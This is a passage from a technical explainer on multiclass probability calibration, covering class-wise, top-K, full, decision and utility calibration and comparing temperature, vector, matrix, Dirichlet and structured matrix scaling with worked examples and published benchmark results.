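Write h_l for the probability that a network gives class l. The network has class-wise calibration if

P(Y = l | h_l = p) = p, for every class l and every probability p.

Of the photographs to which the network gives a 0.3 probability of "wolf", 30% must show wolves. The network will label most of these photographs "dog" or "fox".

Top-K calibration concerns the K highest probabilities and has two definitions. Gupta and Ramdas take the ranks one at a time. Among predictions whose second-highest probability is 0.3, the second-ranked class must be the true one 30% of the time, and the same applies to every rank down to K. With K = 1 this is confidence calibration. Requiring it separately for each class predicted at a given rank gives top-K-label calibration. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, instead add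 the K probabilities together and compare the sum with how often the true class is among the top K. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes top-K calibration in much the same way. This version suits a program that shows its user a shortlist. It is a weak check on the order of the list, because a model that gives its top two classes 0.6 and 0.3, when the true rates are 0.3 and 0.6, still counts as calibrated for K = 2.

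Full calibration uses the whole probability vector, h:

P(Y = l | h = q) = q_l, for every class l and every vector q.

Of all the tumours given the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), 50% must be grade 1, 30% grade 2, 10% grade 3 and 10% grade 4.

### Which conditions imply which

Full calibration implies all the other kinds of calibration. The photographs with a 0.3 probability of "wolf" have many different probability vectors. If the network is fully calibrated, 30% of the photographs with each of those vectors show wolves, so 30% of the combined group do too. The same argument works for the confidence, for any rank and for any sum of probabilities. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, call each partial view a "calibration lens" and prove that a fully calibrated model is calibrated under every lens.

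Top-label calibration does not imply class-wise calibration. Suppose a model always predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the true rates are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The predicted class is right 60% of the time, which matches its confidence, but the other two probabilities are wrong.

Class-wise calibration does not imply confidence calibration either. For example, a three-class model could make three equally common types of prediction, with the classes appearing in every order equally often within each type.

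| Predicted probabilities, highest first | True rates of the same classes |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 |

A class receives a probability of 0.4 when it is ranked first in the first type, where its true rate is 0.5, or second in the second type, where its true rate is 0.3. These cases are equally common, so the average true rate is 0.4. For 0.3 the true rates are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4, which average 0.3, and for 0.1 they are 0.2 and 0.0, which average 0.1. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 already match their true rates. Every class is therefore calibrated at every value. However, the model's confidence is 0.4 only in the first type, where it is right 50% of the time.

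This failure can occur only at confidences of 0.5 or less. Two classes can't both have a probability above one half, so a class given 0.8 is always the predicted class. The inputs given 0.8 for wolf are therefore the same inputs that are labelled wolf with confidence 0.8. For a network that is nearly always confident, such as the CIFAR-10 ResNet with 92% of its predictions above 0.9, perfect class-wise calibration would almost guarantee top-label calibration.

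Even passing all the partial tests doesn't guarantee full calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with six equally common predictions.

| Predicted class | Prediction | True rates |
|---|---|---|
| first | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| first | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) |
| second | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
| second | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) |
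| third | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| third | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

They point out that this model has confidence calibration and class-wise calibration. Averaging the rows shows that it also has top-label calibration and both kinds of top-K calibration, but all six of its predicted vectors differ from the true class frequencies.

The next table lists which kinds of calibration imply which others. Top-K-label calibration at every rank implies class-wise calibration (fourth row) because it groups inputs by class, probability and rank, and merging the ranks gives the groups that class-wise calibration uses.

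| A model with… | Confidence | Top-label | Class-wise | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | yes | not always | not always | not always |
| Top-label calibration | yes | yes | not always | not always |
| Class-wise calibration | not always | not always | yes | not always |
| Top-K-label calibration at every rank | yes | yes | yes | not always |
| Full calibration | yes | yes | yes | yes |

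In his 2026 textbook, Valdenegro-Toro orders the notions by strength as "Confidence < Classwise < Multiclass". The first inequality is wrong because neither confidence calibration nor class-wise calibration implies the other. The second is right if "multiclass" means full calibration, but he illustrates it with a mean calibration error over all the classes, which is zero for the six predictions above.

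With two classes, class-wise, top-label and full calibration are equivalent. Confidence calibration is not equivalent to them, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues mistakenly write that it is. The disease test described earlier, which put the probability of disease 10 points too high for every patient, is confidence calibrated but not calibrated in the other three senses.

### Small numbers from many classes

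The usual score for class-wise calibration is the average of the ECEs computed for each class. With many classes, this average is always tiny. Gupta and Ramdas report that between a ResNet-50 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and one on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, class-wise error fell from 0.0046 to 0.0022 even though top-label ECE (TL-ECE) rose from 0.025 to 0.118. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) reports a class-wise error of 0.000247 and an ECE of 0.0945 for an unadjusted Vision Transformer on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

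The average class-wise error over C classes can't exceed 2/C. For each class, the gap between the predicted probability and the true rate is at most their sum. Averaged over all inputs and summed over all classes, the probabilities come to 1 and so do the rates, so the class-wise errors add up to at most 2. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the maximum average error is 0.002, reached by a network that is certain and wrong on every input.

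Multiplying the average by the number of classes undoes the dilution. The sums are 0.046 for CIFAR-10, 0.22 for CIFAR-100 and 0.247 for ImageNet. The total error is larger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, although chance gaps in small bins probably account for part of the difference. Papers that report the average should also give the ceiling or the sum.

### Why full calibration is hard to verify

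To check full calibration directly, we collect the inputs that share a predicted probability vector and count how many belong to each class. If we round probabilities to steps of 0.1, the number of possible vectors grows with the number of classes as follows.

| Classes | Possible vectors | Average share of 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 909 |
| 3 | 66 | 152 |
| 4 | 286 | 35 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 |
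| 10 | 92,378 | 0.1 |

A real network outputs some vectors far more often than others, so the averages are only a guide. Vaicenavicius and colleagues drew complete reliability diagrams for at most four classes. For CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into three groups and drew arrows on a triangle from the average prediction in each bin to the observed frequencies. This tests the calibration of the groups but not of the classes inside them.

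Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that no method can avoid the counting in general, because telling a fully calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. Suppose a model with 20 classes always gives a probability of 0.1 to each of ten classes and 0 to the rest. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, all equally common. In one case, the true class is drawn afresh from the ten each time, so the model is fully calibrated. In the other, each probability vector always goes with the same one of its ten classes, picked at random beforehand, so the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a class that is certain.

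Data from the two worlds look exactly alike until some vector appears twice. As in the birthday problem, an even chance of a repeat takes about 500 predictions, or about 437,000 with 40 classes, 20 of them given probability 0.05. Pooling similar vectors doesn't help, because Gopalan and colleagues build their proof from vectors that are far apart.

Full calibration can still be tested by checking for some kinds of error and not others. Widmann and colleagues compare predictions in pairs. For each prediction, they subtract the probability vector from the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). They then take the dot product of the two resulting vectors and give more weight to pairs with more similar predictions. If the model is fully calibrated, the products average out to zero, and if similar predictions err in the same direction, the average is positive. This estimate needs no bins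 and is unbiased, but when hardly any two predictions are similar, as in the 20-class example, it has almost no useful data.

Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, assume a simple form for the error. They compare each other class with a baseline class and allow the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities to be off by a shift and a stretch. With ten classes, this gives 18 parameters, few enough to estimate from a modest test set. They then use a standard likelihood-ratio test to check whether the model needs any adjustment. This test can miss errors that take other forms. For Vaicenavicius and colleagues' six predictions, the best-fitting adjustment is no adjustment, so more data wouldn't help the test detect the error.

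A third approach combines the errors differently. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, take the gap for each class in each bin of vectors, multiply it by the bin's share of the data, raise the products to a power p, sum them and take the p-th root. At p = 1 this is ECE for the whole vector. For any p above 1, the number of samples they need to recalibrate a model to within an error ε depends only weakly on the number of classes. At p = ∞, where only the largest product counts, they need about 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

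This avoids the exponential by leaving out small bins. At p = ∞, a bin with less than a fraction ε of the data can't have an error above ε, so the algorithm can ignore it. In the second world of the 20-class example, every bin is that small, and the error is 1.8 out of a possible 2 at p = 1 but about 0.000005 at p = ∞.

### When the second most likely disease decides the treatment

How much calibration beyond the top class matters depends on how the probabilities will be used. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a probability of 0.6 for a viral infection, 0.3 for a bacterial one and 0.1 for an allergy. Antibiotics help only against the bacterial infection. If missing it does four times as much harm as a needless course of antibiotics, the doctor should prescribe them when the probability of a bacterial infection is above 0.2. The decision therefore depends on the probability of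 the second most likely disease.

Suppose the model is top-label calibrated and the true rates are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The doctor prescribes antibiotics, expecting 0.7 units of harm per patient, but the actual harm is 0.9. Withholding them would have caused only 0.4. She needs class-wise calibration here, which means that 30% of all patients given a 0.3 probability of a bacterial infection have one.

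Class-wise calibration is not enough when an action depends on several classes together. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know whether an image shows an animal, when the only animal classes are cats and dogs. The natural estimate is the sum of the cat and dog probabilities. In this invented case, with four equally common predictions, each class is calibrated at each predicted value.

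| Prediction (cat, dog, car, ship) | True rates | Predicted chance of an animal | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.0, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This couldn't happen with three classes, since the chance of either of two classes is one minus the chance of the third. But the predictions can still lead to bad decisions if the stakes differ between classes. For example, Vaicenavicius and colleagues' six predictions could be diagnoses, with a treatment that does 1 unit of good against disease 1, none against disease 2 and 2 units against disease 3, but does 1.45 units of harm to every patient. For patients with the prediction (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the expected benefit is 1.5, so the doctor treats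 them. The true benefit is 1.4, so the treatment does more harm than good.

### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define calibration by the decisions themselves. A user has a list of actions and a loss for each combination of action and true class, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's probabilities. The model is decision calibrated for a set of losses if

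E[loss(Ŷ, δ(h))] = E[loss(Y, δ(h))]

for every loss in the set and every decision rule δ that is optimal for some loss in the set. Here Ŷ stands for a class drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. The left side is the average loss the user expects and the right side is the average loss she suffers.

So her forecast of her own losses is accurate, and she can't do better by switching to another rule in the set. She always picks the action with the lowest expected loss, so her rule's expected loss is no higher than any other rule's. Expected loss equals actual loss for every rule in the set, so her actual loss is no higher either.

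Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence, class-wise and full calibration are special cases of decision calibration. Confidence calibration is decision calibration for users who either name a class, with a loss of 1 if they are wrong, or say "I don't know" for a fixed loss. An example is a hospital that refers doubtful diagnoses to a doctor and treats all mistakes as equally bad. Class-wise calibration is decision calibration for users who answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" about one class. Full calibration is decision calibration for all users, with any loss function.

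The notion is practical because most users have only a few actions. A user with K actions divides the probability vectors into at most K regions with straight boundaries, and only the average error in each region affects her. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to check calibration for all such users grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of actions and classes. In the 20-class example, the second world's errors nearly cancel in any region large enough to matter, so they would hardly affect a user with two actions, even though full calibration requires checking for them.

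To correct a model, they search for the division of its predictions into regions that gives the largest average errors, shift the predictions in each region by that region's average error, and repeat. They tried this on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, where a hospital had to choose whether to treat. The hospital's losses were generally much greater than the model's probabilities implied, but after the correction the actual and expected losses almost matched. On ImageNet, the benefit was smaller with 1,000 classes than with ten. They warn that the guarantee applies to the hospital's average loss over many patients and not to the loss for any one patient.

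Gopalan and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no algorithm can find the worst division in polynomial time, even for two actions. Zhao and colleagues search for it with gradient descent on a softened version of the problem, which may miss it. Gopalan and colleagues instead propose projected smooth calibration, which requires the summed probability of every set of classes to be close to calibrated and replaces sharp thresholds with gradual ones. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time for any fixed tolerance, but the polynomial's degree rises as the tolerance shrinks.

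### Utility calibration

The problem is much easier if the user is known. Hegazy and colleagues start from one utility function, which gives the value of each outcome to a user who has acted on the model's probabilities. The user can calculate the expected utility of each input from those probabilities. To find the utility calibration error, take all the inputs whose expected utility lies in some range, and multiply the gap between their average expected and average actual utility by the share of inputs in that range. The error is the largest such product over all ranges. For the patients given antibiotics, the expected harm was 0.7 and the actual harm was 0.9, so the error would be 0.2 if they were the only patients.

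This sorts inputs by a single number, so the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of test predictions, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of classes. Hegazy and colleagues also prove that a user who acts whenever the expected utility passes some threshold could gain at most twice the calibration error by readjusting those expectations without changing their order. This guarantees less than decision calibration does, because the user learns what to expect from her rule, but another rule might still serve her better.

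Searching a whole family of users for the worst one is again hard, so Hegazy and colleagues instead draw 1,500 utility functions at random and plot the distribution of the errors. On ImageNet they did this for utilities that give each true class a fixed payoff, and for utilities that depend on how high the model ranked the true class. The unadjusted Vision Transformer did worst on both. Of the five recalibration methods they compared, vector scaling was the best for the rank-based utilities and the worst for the fixed payoffs.

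## Temperature scaling and its relatives

The simplest recalibration method, temperature scaling, fits a single number. Later methods choose that number differently or fit more of them.

### Dividing the logits

Temperature scaling has four steps.

1. Set aside a calibration set.
2. Run the trained network on it and store the logits.
3. Find the number T, called the temperature, for which dividing every logit by T gives the lowest average log loss.
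4. Divide the logits of each new input by T before applying softmax.

The photograph with logits 4, 2 and 0 for dog, wolf and fox had probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 its logits become 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted class is still dog. Any T above 1 lowers the confidence, and as T grows, all three probabilities approach one third. Any T below 1 raises the confidence, which approaches 1 as T shrinks towards 0.

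In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out that temperature scaling can be done without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. For T = 2 this means taking square roots, so the dog goes from being 7.4 times as probable as the wolf to 2.7 times.

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician D. R. Cox. In 1958, Cox fitted the same parameter to yes/no forecasts to test whether they were calibrated.

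### What the best temperature matches

Write β for 1/T. For an input with logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and true class y, the log loss is

log(Σ e^(βz_k)) − βz_y.

The loss on a single example is a convex function of β = 1/T. Mattei and Loureiro show that its second derivative is the variance of the logit of a class drawn at random from the model's probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. The average loss over the calibration set is therefore convex too, so any minimum a search finds is the global one. Guo and colleagues found the best T in about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

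*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) found that Guo et al.'s published code for temperature scaling did not always converge. In tests on tabular data, that code raised log loss by 0.028 on average, while a better implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the code.

At the temperature T that minimizes log loss, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities. Equivalently, the observed log loss equals the expected log loss. Suppose 100 calibration photographs all have logits of 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 0 for fox, and they show 70 dogs, 17 wolves and 13 foxes. The average logit of the true class is 0.70 × 4 + 0.17 × 2 = 3.14. Before scaling, the model's probabilities give an expected logit of 3.70 and an expected log loss of 0.44,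 but the observed log loss is 1.00. At a T of about 2.02, the expected logit falls to 3.14 and both losses are 0.84.

The confidence is still wrong at that temperature. It is 0.66, but 70% of the photographs show dogs. A single temperature can match only one average, and minimizing log loss matches one that depends on the wolves and foxes as well as the dogs.

Guo and colleagues also derive temperature scaling from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy is the expected log loss when labels are drawn from the predicted probabilities, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. They choose the probabilities for the calibration inputs that have the most entropy while satisfying the condition above, that the expected logit matches the average logit of the true class. Setting the derivatives to zero, with a multiplier λ on the condition, gives each class a probability proportional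 to e^(λz), where z is its logit. This is temperature scaling with T = 1/λ.

So temperature scaling assumes as little as possible beyond that one average. The derivation doesn't show that matching one average is enough. If we required a separate match for each class, the same argument would produce a method with more parameters.

### A calibration set without mistakes

If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, lowering T always lowers the loss, so fitting drives T toward 0 and every confidence toward 1. Those confidences are correct if the network never errs. More often, as Mattei and Loureiro note, the calibration set is too small. A network that is right on 98% of inputs has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them.

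They mention two remedies. One is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never make the network more confident, but this would also prevent it from correcting an underconfident network. The other is light smoothing, which in effect adds a few imaginary mistakes to the calibration set.

### The only linear rescaling that keeps every prediction

Temperature scaling belongs to a family of methods that multiply the vector of logits by a matrix and add a fixed offset for each class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only member of the family that never changes the predicted class.

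The proof uses simple logit vectors. If all the logits are 0, the classes are tied and must stay tied, so every class needs the same offset. The multipliers must be equal too. If we multiplied the dog logit by 1.1 and left the wolf logit alone, a photograph with logits of 4 for dog and 4.2 for wolf would end up with 4.4 and 4.2, and the prediction would change from wolf to dog. Other ties show that each logit must contribute the same amount to every other class's new logit. Adding the same amount to all the logits has no effect on softmax, so only the common multiplier remains.

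For very accurate classifiers, Mattei and Loureiro therefore recommend temperature scaling over the more flexible linear methods. But temperature scaling keeps every prediction the same, which isn't always desirable. If a network assigns too much probability to dogs and too little to wolves, a good correction should change some of its predictions from dog to wolf.

### Guo et al.'s results

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with vector and matrix scaling, which are more flexible linear methods, and with three binning methods, the simplest of which is histogram binning. The table gives the ECE for nine of their 19 combinations of dataset and network.

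| Dataset and network | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 10.37% | 1.18% | 1.09% | 21.87% | 2.68% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.09% | 13.24% | 6.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge | 4.36% |
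| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30% | 2.35% | 2.37% | 10.50% | 1.74% |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 | 0.44% | 0.17% | 0.27% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 20 News, text network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% | 3.60% |
| Reuters, text network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 1.75% |

For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% by fitting a single parameter. Chance alone could produce an ECE of 1.4%, so the result is compatible with perfect confidence calibration. Matrix scaling, which had to estimate 10,100 parameters from 5,000 images, raised the same network's ECE to 25.49% and its test error from 27.83% to 38.77%.

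Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments in Guo et al. (2017), so the results don't quite support the paper's claim that it "outperforms all other methods on the vision tasks". Binning did better on Cars, SVHN and the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, and vector scaling did better on two of the CIFAR-100 networks. On each of the four text tasks, at least one other method had a lower ECE than temperature scaling.

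Many of these differences are too small to matter. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, the best binning method had a calibration error of 0.54%, against 0.83% for temperature scaling, but chance could account for up to about 0.75% in either figure. The claim is better supported by log loss, on which temperature scaling beat all three binning methods in all 19 experiments, although vector or matrix scaling did slightly better in seven of the 15 image experiments. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that smooth methods outperform binning across nearly 2,000 experiments. Guo and colleagues also binned each class separately, which changed many predictions; histogram binning raised the ImageNet network's classification error from 22% to 48%.

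### Other ways to choose the temperature

In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) choose T directly so that average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so only one temperature meets this condition, and bisection will find it. For the 100 photographs with 70 dogs, expectation consistency gives T = 1.77, where the confidence is 0.70.

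In practice, temperature scaling and expectation consistency usually choose similar temperatures. On eight image classifiers, expectation consistency gave an equal or slightly lower ECE. The largest difference was half a percentage point, and the Brier scores were almost identical. The choice of method mattered more in simulations where the true probabilities did not follow a sigmoid curve. When the true probabilities jumped between 0, one half and 1, the temperatures differed by about 30% even with plenty of training data, and expectation consistency had the lower ECE. This is partly because expectation consistency matches average confidence to average accuracy, the two quantities that ECE compares. It can still leave the network overconfident at high confidences and underconfident at low ones.

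Le Coz and colleagues change the loss instead. They argue that ordinary log loss lowers confidence in a wrong prediction only indirectly, by raising the probability of the true class, since the probabilities must sum to one. Their top-versus-all method applies log loss to the yes/no question of whether the prediction is correct. With confidence s, the loss is −log(s) for a correct prediction and −log(1 − s) for a wrong one. If the photograph with confidence 0.87 doesn't show a dog, the loss is 2.02 whether it shows a wolf or a fox. Ordinary log loss would be 2.14 for the wolf and 4.14 for the fox.

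This helped most when there were many classes. For ConvNeXt models on ImageNet, ECE after temperature scaling fell from 3.67% to 2.25%, and for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 it fell from 4.65% to 2.96%. On CIFAR-10 it rose slightly, from 1.20% to 1.25%. Le Coz and colleagues say the method is unlikely to help with class-wise calibration, because it does not use the probabilities of the other classes.

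Their results for RoBERTa, a language model they used to sort questions into ten topics, look odd. Its ECE was 19.59% before scaling, 12.39% after ordinary temperature scaling and 12.38% with the new loss. Two different losses are unlikely to have their minimum at almost the same poor temperature. The search for the best temperature may have stopped early both times, as it did in Guo et al.'s code, so these figures are weak evidence that a single temperature can't calibrate the model.

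### Opposite errors at the same confidence

No choice of T can fix a network that is overconfident about one class and equally underconfident about another. The disease test described earlier always had a confidence of 0.8, but its positive results were right 70% of the time and its negative results 90%. Whatever T is, both kinds of result get the same new confidence, c. The average gap by predicted class is

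0.5 × |c − 0.7| + 0.5 × |c − 0.9|,

which is never below 0.10. Log loss selects T = 1, because the pooled accuracy already equals the confidence. Temperature scaling therefore leaves the test exactly as it was.

Platt's method fixes this with a second parameter. It replaces z, the logit for having the disease, with az + b. Here z is 1.39 after a positive result and −1.39 after a negative one. Setting a = 1.10 and b = −0.675 lowers the predicted probability of disease to the correct value in both cases, from 0.8 to 0.7 after a positive result and from 0.2 to 0.1 after a negative one.

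With three or more classes, temperature scaling can give different confidences to two inputs that had the same confidence before scaling, but only if their remaining probability is spread differently over the other classes. At T = 2, the confidence for (0.6, 0.4, 0) drops from 0.6 to 0.55, while the confidence for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) drops to 0.46. The result doesn't depend on which class has the 0.6.

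Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, found errors of this kind in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, the network's probabilities were systematically too high for one class and too low for another, although the paper is inconsistent about which was which. To test confidence calibration, they simulated 10,000 sets of labels for a perfectly calibrated network. Of these, 170 (1.7%) gave a higher ECE than the real labels, so the test did not reject confidence calibration at their 1% threshold. The same kind of test firmly rejected class-wise calibration.

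### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

The more flexible linear methods can correct such errors because they treat classes differently.

| Method | What it fits | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one divisor for all logits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | a multiplier and an offset for each class | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | a weight for each pair of classes and an offset for each class | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
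| Dirichlet scaling | the same as matrix scaling, but for log probabilities | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Vector scaling can make a network less confident about dogs and more confident about wolves. Matrix scaling can also use one class's logit to adjust another class's probability, which helps when a network confuses two particular classes.

Kull and colleagues derive Dirichlet scaling by assuming that the network's probability vectors for each true class follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over probability vectors. Bayes' rule then gives the correct probabilities as a softmax of weighted log probabilities plus offsets. For a network trained on house numbers, one fitted weight raised the probability of class 2 whenever the network gave class 8 a high probability, and the network confused the two classes 26 fewer times.

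Methods more flexible than temperature scaling need more calibration data. In *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026) recalibrated a ResNet-152 on ImageNet that had an ECE of 12.8%. Vector scaling raised the ECE to 43% with 500 calibration images, fewer than one per class, and lowered it only to 10.9% with 5,000. Temperature scaling with 5,000 images lowered it to 2.8%.

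Kull and colleagues dispute Guo and colleagues' conclusion that any method with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularization. They penalize the offsets and the weights that link different classes, which pulls the fit towards a separate multiplier for each class. With this penalty, both matrix and Dirichlet scaling often beat temperature scaling in their experiments, including some with 100 classes. Le Coz and colleagues improved vector scaling by penalizing multipliers far from 1 and using the top-versus-all loss. These changes reduced its ECE for ConvNeXt models on ImageNet from 4.05% to 1.37%, lower than temperature scaling achieved with either loss.

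### Structured matrix scaling

Berta and colleagues begin with the ideal correction in a simple case. Suppose half of all patients are sick, and the model's logit z is normally distributed with mean 2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 2, the true log odds of sickness equal z by Bayes' rule, so the model is already calibrated. If both standard deviations are 2.83, the true log odds are z/2, and temperature scaling with T = 2 corrects the model exactly.

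But if the standard deviation is 2 for the sick and 1 for the healthy, the true log odds are

0.375z² + 2.5z + 0.81.

Temperature scaling cannot reproduce the squared term or the constant. Berta and colleagues prove the corresponding result for many classes, where the number of parameters in the squared terms grows with the cube of the number of classes. They judge this too many to fit, so they use matrix scaling, which omits the squared terms.

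Structured matrix scaling first applies temperature scaling and then fits corrections to it. The corrections are multipliers for single classes, weights between classes, and offsets. Each of these three groups has its own penalty, which gets stronger with the number of parameters and weaker with the size of the calibration set. When data are scarce, the result stays close to plain temperature scaling.

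In tests on 1,365 combinations of model and tabular data, drawn from 65 datasets, temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.0148 on average and structured matrix scaling by 0.0210, while matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 0.0642. Structured matrix scaling was the only method that beat every other by a statistically significant margin. The tests also included image classifiers that other researchers had trained.

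| Dataset and network | Change in log loss: temperature | Structured matrix | Matrix without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | −0.149 | −0.155 | −0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | −0.023 | −0.080 | −0.077 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | −0.602 | −0.608 | +35.361 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | −0.134 | −0.273 | +8.204 |

Dirichlet scaling raised log loss on all five CIFAR-100 networks in this comparison, but the test put the method at a disadvantage. Kull and colleagues recommend tuning the penalties for each dataset, and Berta and colleagues used one fixed setting because the method was so slow to fit.

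### Is miscalibration low dimensional?

When Guo and colleagues fitted vector scaling, the multipliers for the classes were nearly equal, so it did almost the same thing as temperature scaling. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

On the two ResNet-110s in the table above, a single temperature achieved 96% and 99% of the improvement from structured matrix scaling. This is probably because these networks had overfitted by inflating all their logits together, as described earlier, and dividing all the logits by the same number undoes that. The classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also equally common, so there is less for offsets to correct.

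The claim doesn't hold for classifiers in general. Temperature scaling achieved only 29% and 49% of the improvement on the two LeNets, and about 70% on the tabular data. ECE could not have shown this because it pools the classes. The fitted multipliers and log losses are better evidence both for and against the claim.

A single temperature can be insufficient even for calibrating pooled confidence. Zhao, Zhan and Shen pass every logit through the same small neural network, which they train to be invertible so that larger logits stay larger. Their method kept the original accuracy in all their experiments. On the ImageNet ResNet-152, it had an ECE of 0.39% and a log loss of 0.67, against 2.77% and 0.75 for temperature scaling. The ResNet-152 needed a nonlinear correction, but the same correction worked for all 1,000 classes.

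Language models that answer multiple-choice questions may need a separate correction for each answer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares two versions of a recalibration method on Mistral-7B. ECE was 0.314 when all tokens in the model's vocabulary shared one multiplier and one offset, and 0.082 when each token had its own. The paper attributes the difference to errors that vary across the answer options. But accuracy also fell from 59.9% to 51.6%. The paper calls this loss small, but eight points is substantial, and without a proper score for both versions it is unclear which gives better probabilities.

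### Recalibrated models on unfamiliar images

Hekler and colleagues also tested recalibration under distribution shift by fitting each method on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applying it to corrupted or unusual ones.

On ordinary photographs, temperature scaling worked very well for the newer, underconfident models. ConvNeXt's ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.016, and the older ViT's fell from 0.038 to 0.021. Two methods that fit a flexible curve to the confidences did better still. Temperature scaling had little effect on the Swin Transformer.

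Temperature scaling helped less as the corruption became more severe, and eventually it made calibration worse for some models. Hekler and colleagues found that it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest of five severity levels. More complex methods also worsened calibration at those levels. Temperature scaling worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, a milder shift. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration there but worsened it on the much harder ImageNet-A. The older ResNet and ViT improved on both datasets.

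The direction of the original error explains this pattern. An underconfident model needs a T below 1, which raises its confidence to match its accuracy on clean images. The model in the earlier example has 86% accuracy and 77% confidence in clear weather, which fall to 76% and 73% in fog. If scaling adds nine points of confidence in both cases, the model's average confidence equals its accuracy in clear weather, but in fog its confidence rises to 82% and the gap grows from three points to six. An overconfident model needs a T above 1, which lowers its confidence. Unfamiliar images make it more overconfident, so the correction is too small but still in the right direction.

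After recalibration, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift, so they aren't a worse choice. But an engineer who expects fog should include foggy photographs in the calibration set, or at least check the recalibrated model on some before using it.

Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable of the methods they tested on medical images of the kind the models had been fine-tuned for. The flexible curves that had worked best on ImageNet did worse. All the methods helped about as much with photographs of skin lesions as with ordinary photographs, but less with breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

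## Histogram binning, pooled or separate for each predicted class

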